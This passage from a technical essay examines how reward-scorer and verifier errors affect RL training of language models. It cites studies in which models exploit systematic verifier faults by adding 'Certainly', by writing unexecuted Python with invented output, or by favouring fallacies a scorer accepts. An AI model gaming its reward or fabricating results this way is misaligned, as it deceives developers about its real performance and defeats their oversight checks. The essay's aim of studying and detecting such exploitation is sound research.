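| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

This grid supports only limited conclusions because every run used the same seed and the results vary by chance. For example, raising the FNR from 30% to 40% at an FPR of 30% appears to help by 2.6 points. The grid also can't show whether false positives or false negatives are worse. Each problem's errors applied to all 16 answers together, so they either preserved the comparison between answers, reversed it, or erased it by giving every answer the same reward. Plesner and colleagues show that swapping the FPR and FNR leaves the probabilities of these three outcomes unchanged,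 apart from the effect of a penalty for badly formatted answers.

This design also tolerates scoring errors unusually well. With an FNR of 5% and an FPR of 50%, half of the comparisons are lost, but only 2.5% are reversed. A validity scorer, however, judges arguments one at a time and can reward one invalid answer while correctly rejecting the others. When Plesner and colleagues inverted 10% of individual answers or tests instead of whole problems, the best reward fell to 0.864 and 0.854, respectively. They ran only two seeds for each.

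Their two runs with language-model judges are closer to training with a learned scorer. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best reward was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and ended at 0.652, while the rewards the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, so a developer who had checked only for false rejections would have approved both. Despite their title, Plesner and colleagues say they haven't established a safe error rate or robustness to persistent biases.

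### Why a scorer's errors are different

A trained scorer normally gives the same text the same score every time. Training label errors that are equally likely on every text average out and don't change an ideal scorer's verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, so its wrong rewards come mostly from errors that depend on the text. Experiments with random reward errors therefore test the kind of error least likely to carry over from the labels to the rewards.

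The scorer that reversed mid-sentence "if" was wrong about 4% of arguments. If it was wrong equally often on valid and invalid arguments, its FPR and FNR are both 4% and J is 0.92, which suggests that training would be only slightly slower. But J depends on what the model writes. It would fall to 0 if half of the model's arguments depended on such an "if", and to −1 if all of them did.

Hard problems could push the model in that direction. Suppose it writes eight arguments for a problem, all invalid, and the scorer accepts only the one with the reversed "if". GRPO gives that argument an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33 = 2.65 and the others −0.38, so training strongly favors the fallacy. An easy problem where the scorer accepts all eight arguments has no such effect.

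*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) directly compares random errors with repeatable ones. The researchers trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly, and changed the verifier in different ways.

| Verifier's error | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
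| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy falls to almost zero |

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". With "Certainly", the model just added the word to mostly correct solutions, while with "python" it wrote code that was never run and made up the output.

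The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. When the verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the right number, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Accepting them on only one side caused fewer errors at the start but led to lower final accuracy, especially for OLMo.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the differences to how often the model already produces the trigger and whether answers containing it tend to be better or worse than average. Frequent triggers that go with wrong answers lead to collapse, while rare ones tend to die out. The reversed "if" is a trigger that goes with invalid arguments, so its effect should depend on how often the model writes it before training. Nobody appears to have tested this with a validity scorer.

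False rejections did less harm because the model could avoid them. When the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. A model trained with a scorer that wrongly rejects mid-sentence "if" could switch to "if A, then B". This would be harmless unless users needed the other wording.

### What 58 studies suggest

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and reached much the same conclusion, that whether the model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Models appear to tolerate errors mostly when the errors are random. When Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards for 40% of questions, their model scored 72.0% on a math benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. But a Llama model in the same study collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4, so the formula doesn't always hold, even for random errors.

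Two of the results they collected are especially relevant to step-level scorers. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model with such a scorer as the reward, and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when they rephrased the model's answers. Agrawal and colleagues used one to reward whole solutions, and a small model's accuracy on school math problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

Models don't always learn to exploit repeatable false positives. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the natural gaps in a set of unit tests that developers already use. Gupta and Joshi report that the gaps raised the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on new problems, and that false positives didn't spread over 800 training steps. A scorer's scattered, memorized mistakes might also go unexploited, because they have no phrase in common.

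Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical. The tolerance for random errors may carry over to judging argument validity, but it doesn't justify accepting a scorer with a known systematic error.

### Testing a scorer as a reward

A fixed test set can't show what the model will write after training starts, so the developer needs a pilot run. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the false positive and false negative rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting a trusted reward beside the training reward. For an argument-validity scorer, people would judge sampled arguments without seeing the scores. If the scorer accepts 4 of 100 invalid arguments at the start and 30 of 100 later, the model has probably learned to exploit a fault in the scorer, even if the average reward is high.

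Sampling should begin early, since the FPR in the arithmetic experiment reached nearly 100% within about 50 steps. One successful pilot isn't enough, because Li, Wu and Liu found that 5 of 10 runs with the same kind of judge collapsed. At that rate, a single pilot would miss the problem half the time, and five pilots would all miss it 3% of the time.

Occasional correct rewards help, but providing enough of them may be impractical. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one on every tenth step, which largely restored learning where it had stalled. Preventing the collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step. Each step used 256 answers, far more than people trained in logic could judge that often. In most cases the model also kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning, so the fault would remain if the checks stopped.

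### An outside test: FormalRewardBench

A test from another source can reveal faults that the developer's own data shares with the scorer. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) provides 250 pairs of Lean proofs, one correct and one incorrect. Five kinds of fault have 50 pairs each: a small change, a misleading comment, Python code in place of the proof, a typical model mistake, and a long but wrong proof. Checks in Lean confirmed that the correct proofs pass and that the incorrect ones, except for the Python answers, parse but fail.

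The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the correct proof higher in 70.1% of pairs. When it compared the two proofs directly, it chose the correct one in both orders 59.8% of the time. Random choice would give 25% on that test. The best of the models specialized in writing Lean proofs got 24.4%, so being able to write proofs evidently doesn't guarantee being able to judge them.

The labels are more reliable than most validity labels because they don't depend on translation into ordinary language. For the same reason, the benchmark can't detect translation quirks. A scorer could reverse every "if" in English and still read Lean's arrows correctly, while a good scorer of English arguments might fail because it has never seen Lean. A high score would be evidence that the scorer can recognize formal errors, but we could infer little from a low score about its use on prose.

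Some pairs don't test validity. The Python code may solve the problem correctly, and counts as wrong only because the task asked for a Lean proof. Some of the other rejections may be purely technical, like those in LeanPRM. The benchmark only compares two proofs at a time, so it can't show whether a threshold or a stated probability is right. The results for each kind of fault are also imprecise. For example, 35 correct choices out of 50 would have an interval of 56% to 81%.

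The misleading comments are worth adapting for ordinary language. A developer could add "this follows directly from the premises" to invalid arguments and see whether their scores rise. People would still have to check that the edited arguments are invalid, because a more specific comment could supply a missing premise.
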